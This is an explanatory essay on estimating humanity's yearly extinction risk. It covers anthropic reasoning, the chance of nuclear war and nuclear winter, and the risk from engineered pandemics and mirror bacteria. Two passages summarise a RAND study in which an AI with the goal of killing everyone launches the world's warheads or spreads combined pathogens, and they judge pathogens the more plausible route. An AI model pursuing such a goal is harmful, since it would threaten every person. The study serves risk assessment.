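A planner with no time preference should report results for a rate well below the upper bound on h as well as for the bound itself, because an upper bound on h gives only a lower bound on the horizon. If natural causes were the only danger, a rate of 1 in 5 million would make the future nearly six times as valuable as the low rate does. It would also divide the tolerable AI risk by nearly six in Jones's singularity case with a zero net discount rate, where that risk was already only 0.0008%.

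### Whether survivors can trust their own record

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to examine the record, so anyone who looks back will find that their own species survived, whether the danger was small or large. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised this objection about cosmic events that would destroy the planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended it to natural hazards in general. The anthropic shadow is their name for the range of catastrophes that observers could never find in their own past.

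Their simplest model has a catastrophe that happens with probability P in a given period and that humanity survives with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% per million years and Q is 10%, this share is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who relied on their own record would underestimate the frequency of catastrophes by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. The problem is worst for hazards that scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as eruptions. It is milder for supernovae, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies.

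Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this effect could distort their bounds. They assumed that a species needs some time before it can study its past, and recalculated the bounds given that humanity got that far. In one version, the ability arises with the same probability every year. However small that probability is, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would have had to develop the ability quickly. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, typical survivors would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not the 200,000 that humanity does.

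The bounds fail only if science almost never arises early. In the extreme case, a species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science, so having survived that long gives no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in 200 million, and they doubt that an early start for science is even less likely. Cultural development also doesn't seem to have followed a fixed timetable. They point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

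Thomas goes further and argues that the bounds never needed correcting. On this view, people should draw conclusions from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. In the example from Ćirković and colleagues, humanity has lived through eleven periods with one catastrophe. Given that humanity survived, a single catastrophe is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if P is 1/11, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But survival is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2. Together, these facts favour 1/11 by about 70 to 1, the same odds as for someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias eleven times and gets one head.

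Thomas finds the same omission in the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The correction assumes that humanity survived long enough to develop science, but that survival is itself strong evidence of a low extinction rate μ. Once Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood is e^(−μT) multiplied by the chance that science arises within T years. The second factor doesn't depend on μ, so including the evidence restores the original bounds, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

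To test the intuition, Thomas imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could take humanity's long survival as a sign of low risk, and a human with the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise. Some philosophers may resist this step, because they disagree about what people should believe before they know which observer they are. Under one rival approach, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers in their world. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses a Cold War example to show that survival is evidence of safety under this approach as well. If humanity's chance of surviving was either 1% or 90%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, then after humanity survives, the probability that the chance was only 1% falls to 1.1%.

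Near misses offer a separate check, since survivors can observe them. If humanity had survived a very dangerous past by luck, its history should contain some close calls. Toba was one candidate. Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago* describes another, based on a genetic study which estimated that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed small for 117,000 years. But Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, present evidence that this decline is probably a statistical artefact.

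A modeller doesn't have to resolve the philosophical dispute. The bounds don't change if Thomas is right. If the correction is right, they change by less than a factor of two, unless science develops on a nearly fixed schedule.

### Why the method fails for the nuclear age

By the same formula, a short record rules out only high extinction rates. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, from 1945 to 2026. By the looser standard, this excludes only rates above 2.303/81, or about 2.8% per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. By the stricter standard, the limit is 17% per year.

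A record of 81 years is also too short to distinguish between the rates that modellers use. The probability of humanity surviving that long is 99.99% at the low rate, 93% at the middle rate and 86% at the high rate. Rejecting the high rate by the looser standard would take about 1,260 years of survival.

Baum applies the 1/(3n) formula to the first 77 years of nuclear weapons and gets about 0.4% per year, roughly 2,000 times the natural figure. The difference comes entirely from the lengths of the two records. The formula would give the same 0.4% for any harmless invention of 1945, so this figure isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are especially dangerous or that they are safe.

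The low rate therefore limits only the natural part of h. Using it as the whole background rate means assuming that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other human-made dangers add almost nothing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their bounds don't cover these dangers, which they think are probably greater than the natural ones. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If, for illustration, one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his odds imply an extinction risk that year of at least 1 in 3,000, more than 250 times the low rate. Once human-made dangers reach 1 in 10,000 per year, the natural part contributes about 1% of the total at most, so its exact size hardly matters.

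### Whether the old rate applies to eight billion people

The natural bound applies today only if natural dangers have stayed the same or declined. Some have probably declined. Species with large populations, wide ranges and varied diets tend to be safer, and humanity now has all three. Astronomers have also found more than 90% of the large asteroids and comets that come near Earth's orbit, according to Baum, and none is on course to hit Earth.

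Baum still thinks the distant past is a poor guide to natural risk, because people now depend on systems their ancestors didn't have. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done almost no harm earlier in history, but today it could damage power grids, pipelines and satellites. Estimates of how often such storms happen range from once in 100 years to once in 500. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* gives average intervals of no more than a few hundred years for very large eruptions, pandemics and geomagnetic storms. Even a small asteroid could be dangerous if a government mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction.

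These examples are mostly about the collapse of civilization, which Baum considers potentially comparable to extinction in importance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound only the rate of extinction, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A species can survive hundreds of thousands of years of disasters that would each have destroyed an industrial economy. Permanent collapses therefore belong in the effective background rate but don't change the natural extinction rate.

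Natural hazards are harder to classify when modern conditions could make them fatal to everyone. Baum imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, in which nobody would know how to live through a collapse. Travel could also spread a disease that once would have killed only an isolated group. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest asking how much modern life would have to multiply the original risk. For a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, the multiplier would have to be at least 14 under their most cautious bound and 870 under the low rate. Nearly all of that danger would then come from modern conditions, so it belongs with the human-made risks, just as a nuclear war that starts because an asteroid is mistaken for an attack belongs in the estimate for nuclear war.

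## Judging whether nuclear war could cause extinction

The 81 years since 1945 are too few to put a useful limit on the nuclear part of h, so a modeller has to estimate it from the steps by which a war could kill everyone. The explosions alone would fall far short. The greater danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail around the world. The yearly rate of extinction by this route is a product of three probabilities:

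rate = P(large nuclear war in a given year) × P(severe cooling, given the war) × P(nobody survives, given the cooling).

Severe cooling here means cooling that would cut world crop production by at least half. Experts and skilled forecasters differ about fivefold on the chance of war, and climate modellers differ at least twentyfold on how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Most of the disagreement about the final rate is over the chance that nobody survives, for which defensible guesses can differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

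### How likely a large war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on this question, by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%. Spread over about 20 years, the expert and superforecaster figures are 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

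Earlier surveys covered different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament with separate questions on nuclear extinction and nuclear catastrophe, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters estimated the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, and thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm.

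| Year of survey | Event | Who answered | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 experts | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war beginning that year | Forecasters | 0.35% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts | 0.11% |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 0.05% |
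| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 110 experts | 0.25% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 0.05% |

The highest rates are for any nuclear attack, which might be a single bomb, so they are the wrong ones to use in a chain of probabilities that ends in extinction. The rates for larger wars range from about 0.05% to 0.35%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars, so it is hard to say whose estimate deserves more weight.

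These figures are also averages over years in which the risk may differ greatly. The median participant in the 2024 survey thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. Experts also expected a package of six policies, including secure communications between leaders in a crisis, to halve the risk.

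Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) presents a pilot study of whether forecasts can help governments make nuclear war less likely and less harmful. Harvard Kennedy School's seminar announcement *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) again defines a large-scale war as one that kills at least 10 million people.

That threshold of 10 million deaths is low for an extinction estimate, because a war could pass it without cooling the planet much. Participants in the 2024 survey also spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean peninsula. Only the conflict between Russia and NATO involves both Russia and the United States, which together own more than 90% of the world's warheads. Combining the chance of *any* war with 10 million deaths with the consequences of the largest possible war will therefore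 overstate the danger.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single rising column of hot air that pulls in wind from every side. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the effect on the climate depends heavily on how high this column carries the soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises further.

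Australian wildfires showed part of this process in early 2020, when some of their smoke rose from 14 to 30 km in about three months. But most of the smoke stayed below about 22 km, and the National Academies cite evidence that only about 2.5% of it was black carbon. Smoke from a burning city might contain much more black carbon, but nobody has good measurements.

Two wartime cases suggest that the fire and smoke from a bombing depend on the city. The firestorm after the 1943 bombing of Hamburg sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 km, high enough to reach the stratosphere in some conditions. In Nagasaki, the atomic bomb started a fire about a quarter as large as Hiroshima's, probably because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

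Once soot is in the stratosphere, the physics is much better understood. Less sunlight reaches the ground, and land cools within months because soil stores little heat, while the oceans take years. Snow and sea ice then spread and reflect more sunlight, which adds to the cooling. If a war in the Northern Hemisphere put several million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, global cooling would peak about two to four years later. Models disagree on how long the soot would last: the amount drops to about a third of the original in two to three years in one model and in about eight years in another.

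In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would run out of food. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Three of their six cases show the range:

| Soot | War | Largest fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
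| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | United States, Russia and other countries, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even the 7% fall, averaged over the first five years, would be larger than any drop in world crop production since records began in 1961. In the 150 Tg case, croplands cool by more than 10°C on average. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age.

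The hunger figures assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the crops now fed to livestock, and that each country divides its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The last assumption is optimistic for a country that has just lost its main cities. The assumption about trade is pessimistic, and it matters a lot. If countries shared food perfectly, households wasted none and all the animal feed went to people, there would be enough food for everyone even at 47 Tg.

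### The dispute over soot

Xia's cases rest on soot estimates by Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues, which other modellers think are far too high. National Academies set out the disagreement for a war with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. In 2007, Toon and colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 km², as at Hiroshima, and that a city contains about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. Under these assumptions, the war would produce up to about 5 Tg of soot, depending on the country. Robock and colleagues put 5 Tg into the upper troposphere in a climate model and found that the world cooled by up to 1.25°C and precipitation decreased by about 10%.

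In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires that would produce the soot. In their model, only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg of soot rose above 12 km, and the world did not cool by a statistically significant amount. But when they placed 5 Tg directly in the stratosphere, the world cooled by up to 2°C, more than in Robock's model. The two groups therefore broadly agree about the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but their figures for how much soot gets there differ by a factor of 20 to 25.

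Much of the argument is about how much fuel a burning city would provide. Reisner's group based its fuel load on a generic American suburb, which may have much less to burn than a dense Asian city. In 2019 the group replied to its critics with a run that had far more fuel. This produced a firestorm, but little soot reached the stratosphere in the simulation. Some critics doubt that the model can reproduce the firestorms of the Second World War, and if it can't, the run with more fuel is weak evidence. A third set of simulations, by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues in 2020, gave results between those of the first two. Weak fires with plumes of 2 to 4 km had negligible effects on the climate, and the effects grew as the fires became more intense.

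If the Los Alamos ratio also held for the largest war, 150 Tg of soot would shrink to about 7 Tg, close to the smallest case in the table. A war between the United States and Russia would then be horrific but would not cause severe cooling. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for thousands of larger weapons, but the calculation shows how much the risk of nuclear winter depends on the fires.

Congress asked the National Academies to review this science, and their committee did not side with any of the competing views in its 2025 report. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any particular war to an outcome. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. The committee wants different research teams to run the same scenarios so that their results are comparable.

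The National Academies review leans towards smaller wars in its choice of scenarios. The Academies suggest 2,000 warheads for a large exchange between major powers, partly because a country would probably hold back about half its stockpile. That is less than half the number in Xia's worst case. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, at the launch, the Academies recommended paying less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That advice is sensible for most purposes, but a modeller interested in extinction has to consider the extremes. The review also left out radioactive fallout.

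### Why billions of deaths would still leave survivors

Xia's worst case for nuclear winter leaves about a billion people alive and fed after two years. The model starts with 6.7 billion people, of whom 360 million are killed directly and 5.3 billion are left without food. For humans to go extinct, something would have to kill the remaining billion too. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of today's population would leave about 8,000.

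More people would survive where the cooling was milder. Every scenario in the National Academies report places the explosions in the Northern Hemisphere, and land in the Southern Hemisphere would cool less. Soot would take about two years to reach its peak over the southern middle latitudes, which would give people there some time to change crops and build up stores. The south would still be affected, because after two or three years the soot would be spread almost evenly between the hemispheres.

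Australia is the main exception to the famine in Xia's 150 Tg case. It gets almost half its calories from wheat once trade stops, and in the model its wheat harvest falls only slightly or even rises. This result is uncertain because it depends on a simulation of spring wheat. Australia and New Zealand would probably also receive many refugees. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how islands could survive global catastrophes, reached a similar conclusion when they compared 38 island countries on food production, energy, manufacturing and other kinds of resilience, and ranked Australia and New Zealand highest. Both countries import fuel and machine parts, so their industries could fail even if their people had enough to eat.

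Food would also last longer for a small population than the global figures suggest. If the world had three months of food in storage, that stock would have enough calories to feed 80 million people for 25 years, provided it didn't spoil and they could get to it. Fish would decline less than crops, since the growth of ocean plants falls by 37% in the 150 Tg case. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Producing these for billions of people would take working factories and a lot of cooperation, but a few thousand survivors would need far less.

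The researcher Luisa Rodriguez drew on these considerations in 2020 to argue that even a war that killed most of humanity would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Hundreds of millions of survivors would live in many separate groups, with different climates and sources of food, and would inherit the stores and tools of a much larger population. Violence might destroy some groups, but it would be less likely to reach the others as survivors became fewer and further apart. Rodriguez reached this conclusion despite estimates that imply about 630 million expected deaths from wars between the United States and Russia before 2050.

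The argument is strongest if the groups' fates are independent. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died would be about 1 in 23,000. But ten years without a harvest anywhere would threaten every group at once, and multiplying their separate chances would then give a number that is much too low. The risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on how likely it is that a single cause reaches every group, including those on remote islands with stored food.

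RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether nuclear war, pathogens or malicious changes to the climate could cause human extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In its nuclear scenario, an AI with the goal of killing everyone can launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Vermeer reports that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People are too spread out to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even an attack on the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

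This is good evidence about ordinary wars, because no government would choose its targets to end the species. The team was evidently willing to be wrong, which reduces the concern that its starting hypothesis biased its findings. It began with the hypothesis that AI could not be shown to threaten extinction in any scenario, and gave that up for engineered pathogens. However, the RAND study does not give a probability. "Most likely" could mean a 10% chance of extinction or one in a million, and h would be very different in the two cases.

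### An estimate of 1 in 170 billion

Vasco Grilo, who has written a series of estimates of catastrophic risks, puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion. Grilo's starting estimate for wars in general is lower, at about 1 in 16 trillion. That kind of estimate comes from fitting a curve to the death tolls of past wars and extending it until the toll equals the world's population.

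The Second World War killed about 80 million people, roughly 3% of humanity, so the curve has to be extended from 3% to 100% to cover extinction. This assumes that the largest wars would kill in the same ways as smaller ones, but no past war has caused crops to fail across the whole planet. Scientists first suggested in 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima, that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. This is now the main reason to worry that nuclear war could cause extinction, and anyone fitting a curve to past wars in 1981 would have left it out.

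There may be other mechanisms that nobody has studied properly. In one simulation of a 150 Tg war, the world loses up to 75% of its ozone, so strong ultraviolet light would reach the surface as the smoke cleared. Some researchers think a very large injection of soot could cause a century of ice-age conditions. Neither would obviously kill everyone, but a group that survived the famine might not also survive these effects, or a new disease on top of them.

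When Grilo posted these figures in a discussion of another researcher's model, the researcher objected to giving precise probabilities for events we know almost nothing about. Grilo answered that the upper end of the range must be low too. If the average estimate is 1 in 10 billion, there can't be a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1 in a billion, because that alone would push the average above 1 in 10 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the estimated average, which an unknown mechanism would change.

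Suppose there is a 1% chance that Grilo's method misses something and the true rate is 1 in a million per year. The average is then at least 1 in 100 million, about 1,700 times Grilo's figure of 1 in 170 billion. To stay near that figure, Grilo would have to put the chance of such a mistake below about 1 in 170,000. Few methods for predicting unprecedented events justify that much confidence. Grilo also combined estimates for nuclear war with a geometric mean, which gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does.

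The evidence that some people would survive a nuclear war supports a low probability of extinction much better than it supports a probability with eleven zeros after the decimal point.

### Two worked estimates

The table below shows each step of the chain for a cautious modeller and a sceptical one. The chances of war come from the 2024 survey. The other inputs are illustrative because no source gives them in this form.

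| | Cautious | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a war with at least 10 million deaths | 0.25% (experts) | 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| Chance of severe cooling, given the war | 30% (illustrative) | 2% (illustrative) |
| Chance that nobody survives, given severe cooling | 1% (illustrative) | 1 in 100,000 (illustrative) |
| Yearly extinction rate from nuclear war | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

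To estimate cooling, the cautious modeller and the sceptic both assume that about 40% of these wars would involve the United States and either Russia or China, in line with the even spread of risk in the survey. The cautious modeller thinks 75% of those wars would cause severe cooling, while the sceptic, who finds the Los Alamos work more convincing, thinks 5% would. For simplicity, neither counts severe cooling from a war between India and Pakistan.

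The two rates differ by a factor of 75,000, of which the chance of war contributes a factor of 5, the chance of severe cooling 15, and the chance that nobody survives 1,000. Better forecasts of war would therefore narrow the range very little.

Even the cautious rate is about 120 times lower than the middle rate of 0.09% a year. At the experts' estimated chance of war, nuclear war alone could produce the middle rate only if more than a third of all wars with 10 million deaths killed everyone. I can find no support for that in nuclear winter research.

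Anyone defending the middle rate has to either point to other causes of extinction or count wars that people survive but from which civilization never recovers.

The choice between the two settings matters for a planner with no time preference. Adding the cautious rate to the low rate of 1 in 870,000 a year shortens the expected future from 870,000 years to about 116,000, while adding the sceptical rate leaves it almost unchanged. With a time preference of even 0.1% a year, the choice hardly matters, because the effective horizon is between 990 and 1,000 years in both cases.

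A modeller who finds both settings equally plausible should average the rates to get this year's risk, about 1 in 270,000. To estimate the expected length of the future, the modeller should instead average the two horizons, because if the true rate is low, it stays low in every later year. The result is about 490,000 years, more than twice the roughly 200,000 years implied by the averaged rate.

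## Judging whether a pandemic could cause extinction

Nuclear war can explain very little of the middle rate, so the next candidate is disease. Epidemics have caused the largest death tolls in history. A pathogen also multiplies on its own, so a single release could reach billions of people, while a nuclear war on that scale would take thousands of warheads.

The low rate already includes natural pandemics, because humanity's survival record covers every natural cause. A modeller needs to add only the risk from pathogens that people create or modify. Published estimates of that risk run from about 1 in 60 million to about 1 in 3,000 per year, a much wider range than for h as a whole.

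### Why natural diseases rarely wipe out their hosts

A disease that passes from person to person needs a steady supply of new hosts. As people die, the survivors meet fewer others, and in simple models the disease disappears once the population is sparse enough, before everyone has died. Isolated groups may never catch it, and some people carry rare genes that protect them. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) add that pathogens often spread less well as they become deadlier, so evolution could work against the most lethal strains.

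Extinctions of other species mostly fit this picture. In 2006, Smith, Sax and Lafferty could attribute only 31 of 833 known plant and animal extinctions (3.7%) to infectious disease. The true share is probably higher, because disease leaves little evidence once a species is gone. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, two native rat species vanished within about a decade after black rats arrived in 1899. Researchers could link the loss to a parasite of black rats only because museums had kept specimens of the native rats from before and after that date.

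The worst known wildlife disease is a skin fungus that has wiped out more than 70 species of amphibians. It persists even when its victims become rare, because it also lives in water and in species that tolerate it. A pathogen with such a reservoir can keep killing until no victims are left, so it is an exception to the argument that diseases die out as their victims become rare. Small island populations are also vulnerable. Humans are numerous and widespread, but they share some diseases with animals, which could act as a reservoir.

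The worst human epidemics killed these shares of the people exposed to them:

| Epidemic | Population | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | World | 1–5% |
| Plague of Justinian, 6th century | World | Over 10% |
| Black Death | Europe | Over 25% |
| Epidemics after European contact | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% |
| Epidemics after European contact | Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America | 98% |

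The people in the last two rows met several new diseases at once and had no immunity to any of them. Even if a pandemic killed 98% of humanity today, about 160 million people would survive. For only 8,000 to survive, the surviving share would have to be 20,000 times smaller, far below any in the table.

### Why engineered pathogens could be worse

Evolution does not tend to produce diseases that kill everyone, but a person might try to make one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that no existing disease combines all the worst properties, although each occurs in some disease. Rabies kills almost everyone who goes untreated, the 1918 influenza reached nearly every community on Earth, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. They worry that advances in biotechnology might allow someone to combine such traits.

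At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the last century, and historians list 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. There is no evidence that any of these programmes tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think a state could still want one as a deterrent, especially if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. A few private groups have wanted extinction for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for that purpose but never had the ability to achieve it.

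The record of past attacks is almost useless for estimating the worst case. Of 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused any deaths, killing five people. Humanity's survival since the invention of genetic engineering a little over 50 years ago is also weak evidence, because under the looser standard from the natural-risk method it excludes only extinction rates above about 4% per year.

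### Three methods with very different answers

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly risk in three ways and described all the results as rough guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimates were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Spread over 92 years, these are about 1 in 4,600 and 1 in 180,000 per year. The natural figure is nearly five times the low rate. Perhaps the participants thought that modern travel had made natural diseases more dangerous, or they didn't compare their answers with the survival record.

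Another method multiplied a chain of probabilities, starting with laboratory accidents. A 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". Because existential catastrophes include permanent collapses of civilization, the result is closer to an effective background rate than to a pure extinction rate.

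For the remaining method they used a power law, a curve on which the share of events that kill at least x people is

P(deaths ≥ x) = x^(−α).

For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, earlier researchers had put α at about 0.5, so attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Extending the curve puts 0.0014% of attacks above 5 billion deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would lead to extinction. For wars, α is 0.41, which puts 0.01% of wars above 5 billion deaths. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for such a toll, and again a 10% chance of extinction.

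| Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 1 in 4,600 |
| Laboratory chain, high end | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Laboratory chain, low end | 1 in 62 million |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 2 million |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of nearly 14,000. The two calculated estimates are closer to each other, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because both rely on a guess about how often a catastrophic pandemic would cause extinction.

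The power-law estimate for terrorism also includes attacks that the formula doesn't cover. The formula assigns a probability of 1 to at least one death, so it gives the share of *deadly* attacks that reach a given size. But 41 of the 42 recorded incidents killed nobody. Using one deadly attack in about 42 years, instead of one every year, lowers the estimate from 1 in 700,000 to about 1 in 30 million.

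Millett and Snyder-Beattie still consider their calculated estimates conservative, because historical data can't reflect future technology that would make advanced weapons cheaper and easier to build. They also argue that uncertainty about a very low probability is usually a reason to raise the estimate, as with the figure of 1 in 170 billion for nuclear war.

Toby Ord's estimate is higher than any of these. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, or about 0.034% a year. That would account for more than a third of the middle rate, compared with about a quarter for the survey figure. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized Ord's estimate as too high. Ord offered it as a judgment about the order of magnitude, so a modeller shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

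### Mirror-image bacteria

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists describe a danger unlike any past disease (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse together, but scientists might eventually build one.

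Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems as an invasive species and cause deadly infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create such an organism.

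Two of the usual protections against extinction would be weaker in this scenario. The bacteria could persist in soil, water and wildlife after human hosts became rare, much as the amphibian fungus does, so an isolated community might still be exposed to them eventually. They could also destroy crops, threatening people who had avoided infection. Mirror versions of antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could use them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through nature.

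They do not predict extinction, however, or give a probability for it. Several steps in the argument are also untested. Mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies in experiments, but the body might make antibodies against proteins on the surface of a living mirror cell, according to material from the National Academies. Nobody has tested this. A mirror bacterium might also compete poorly in the wild because it would have trouble using many natural nutrients.

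Scientists responded to the warning unusually quickly. Two scientists who helped write it reported in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium and that two American philanthropic organizations refused to fund such work.

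It is harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror molecules are useful in their own right, partly because they break down slowly in the body and could make longer-lasting drugs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Mirror Life Threats* finds no practical benefit in a complete mirror organism and proposes boundaries for research, checks on buyers of critical materials, and conditions on funding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation.

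In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that building it would take another 10 to 30 years even if people were trying. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports some progress on detection by November.

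To include mirror life, a modeller has to supply the missing probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that someone creates and releases a dangerous mirror bacterium this century, and a 1% chance that such a release would kill everyone. The average risk is then about 1 in 100,000 per year, nearly nine times the low rate. But a constant yearly rate describes this risk badly, because very little of it falls in the next few years and a successful ban could keep it small for much longer.

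### RAND's scenario and the problem of the last survivors

RAND's 2025 study found that an AI trying to kill everyone could more plausibly do it with pathogens than with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American that a single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

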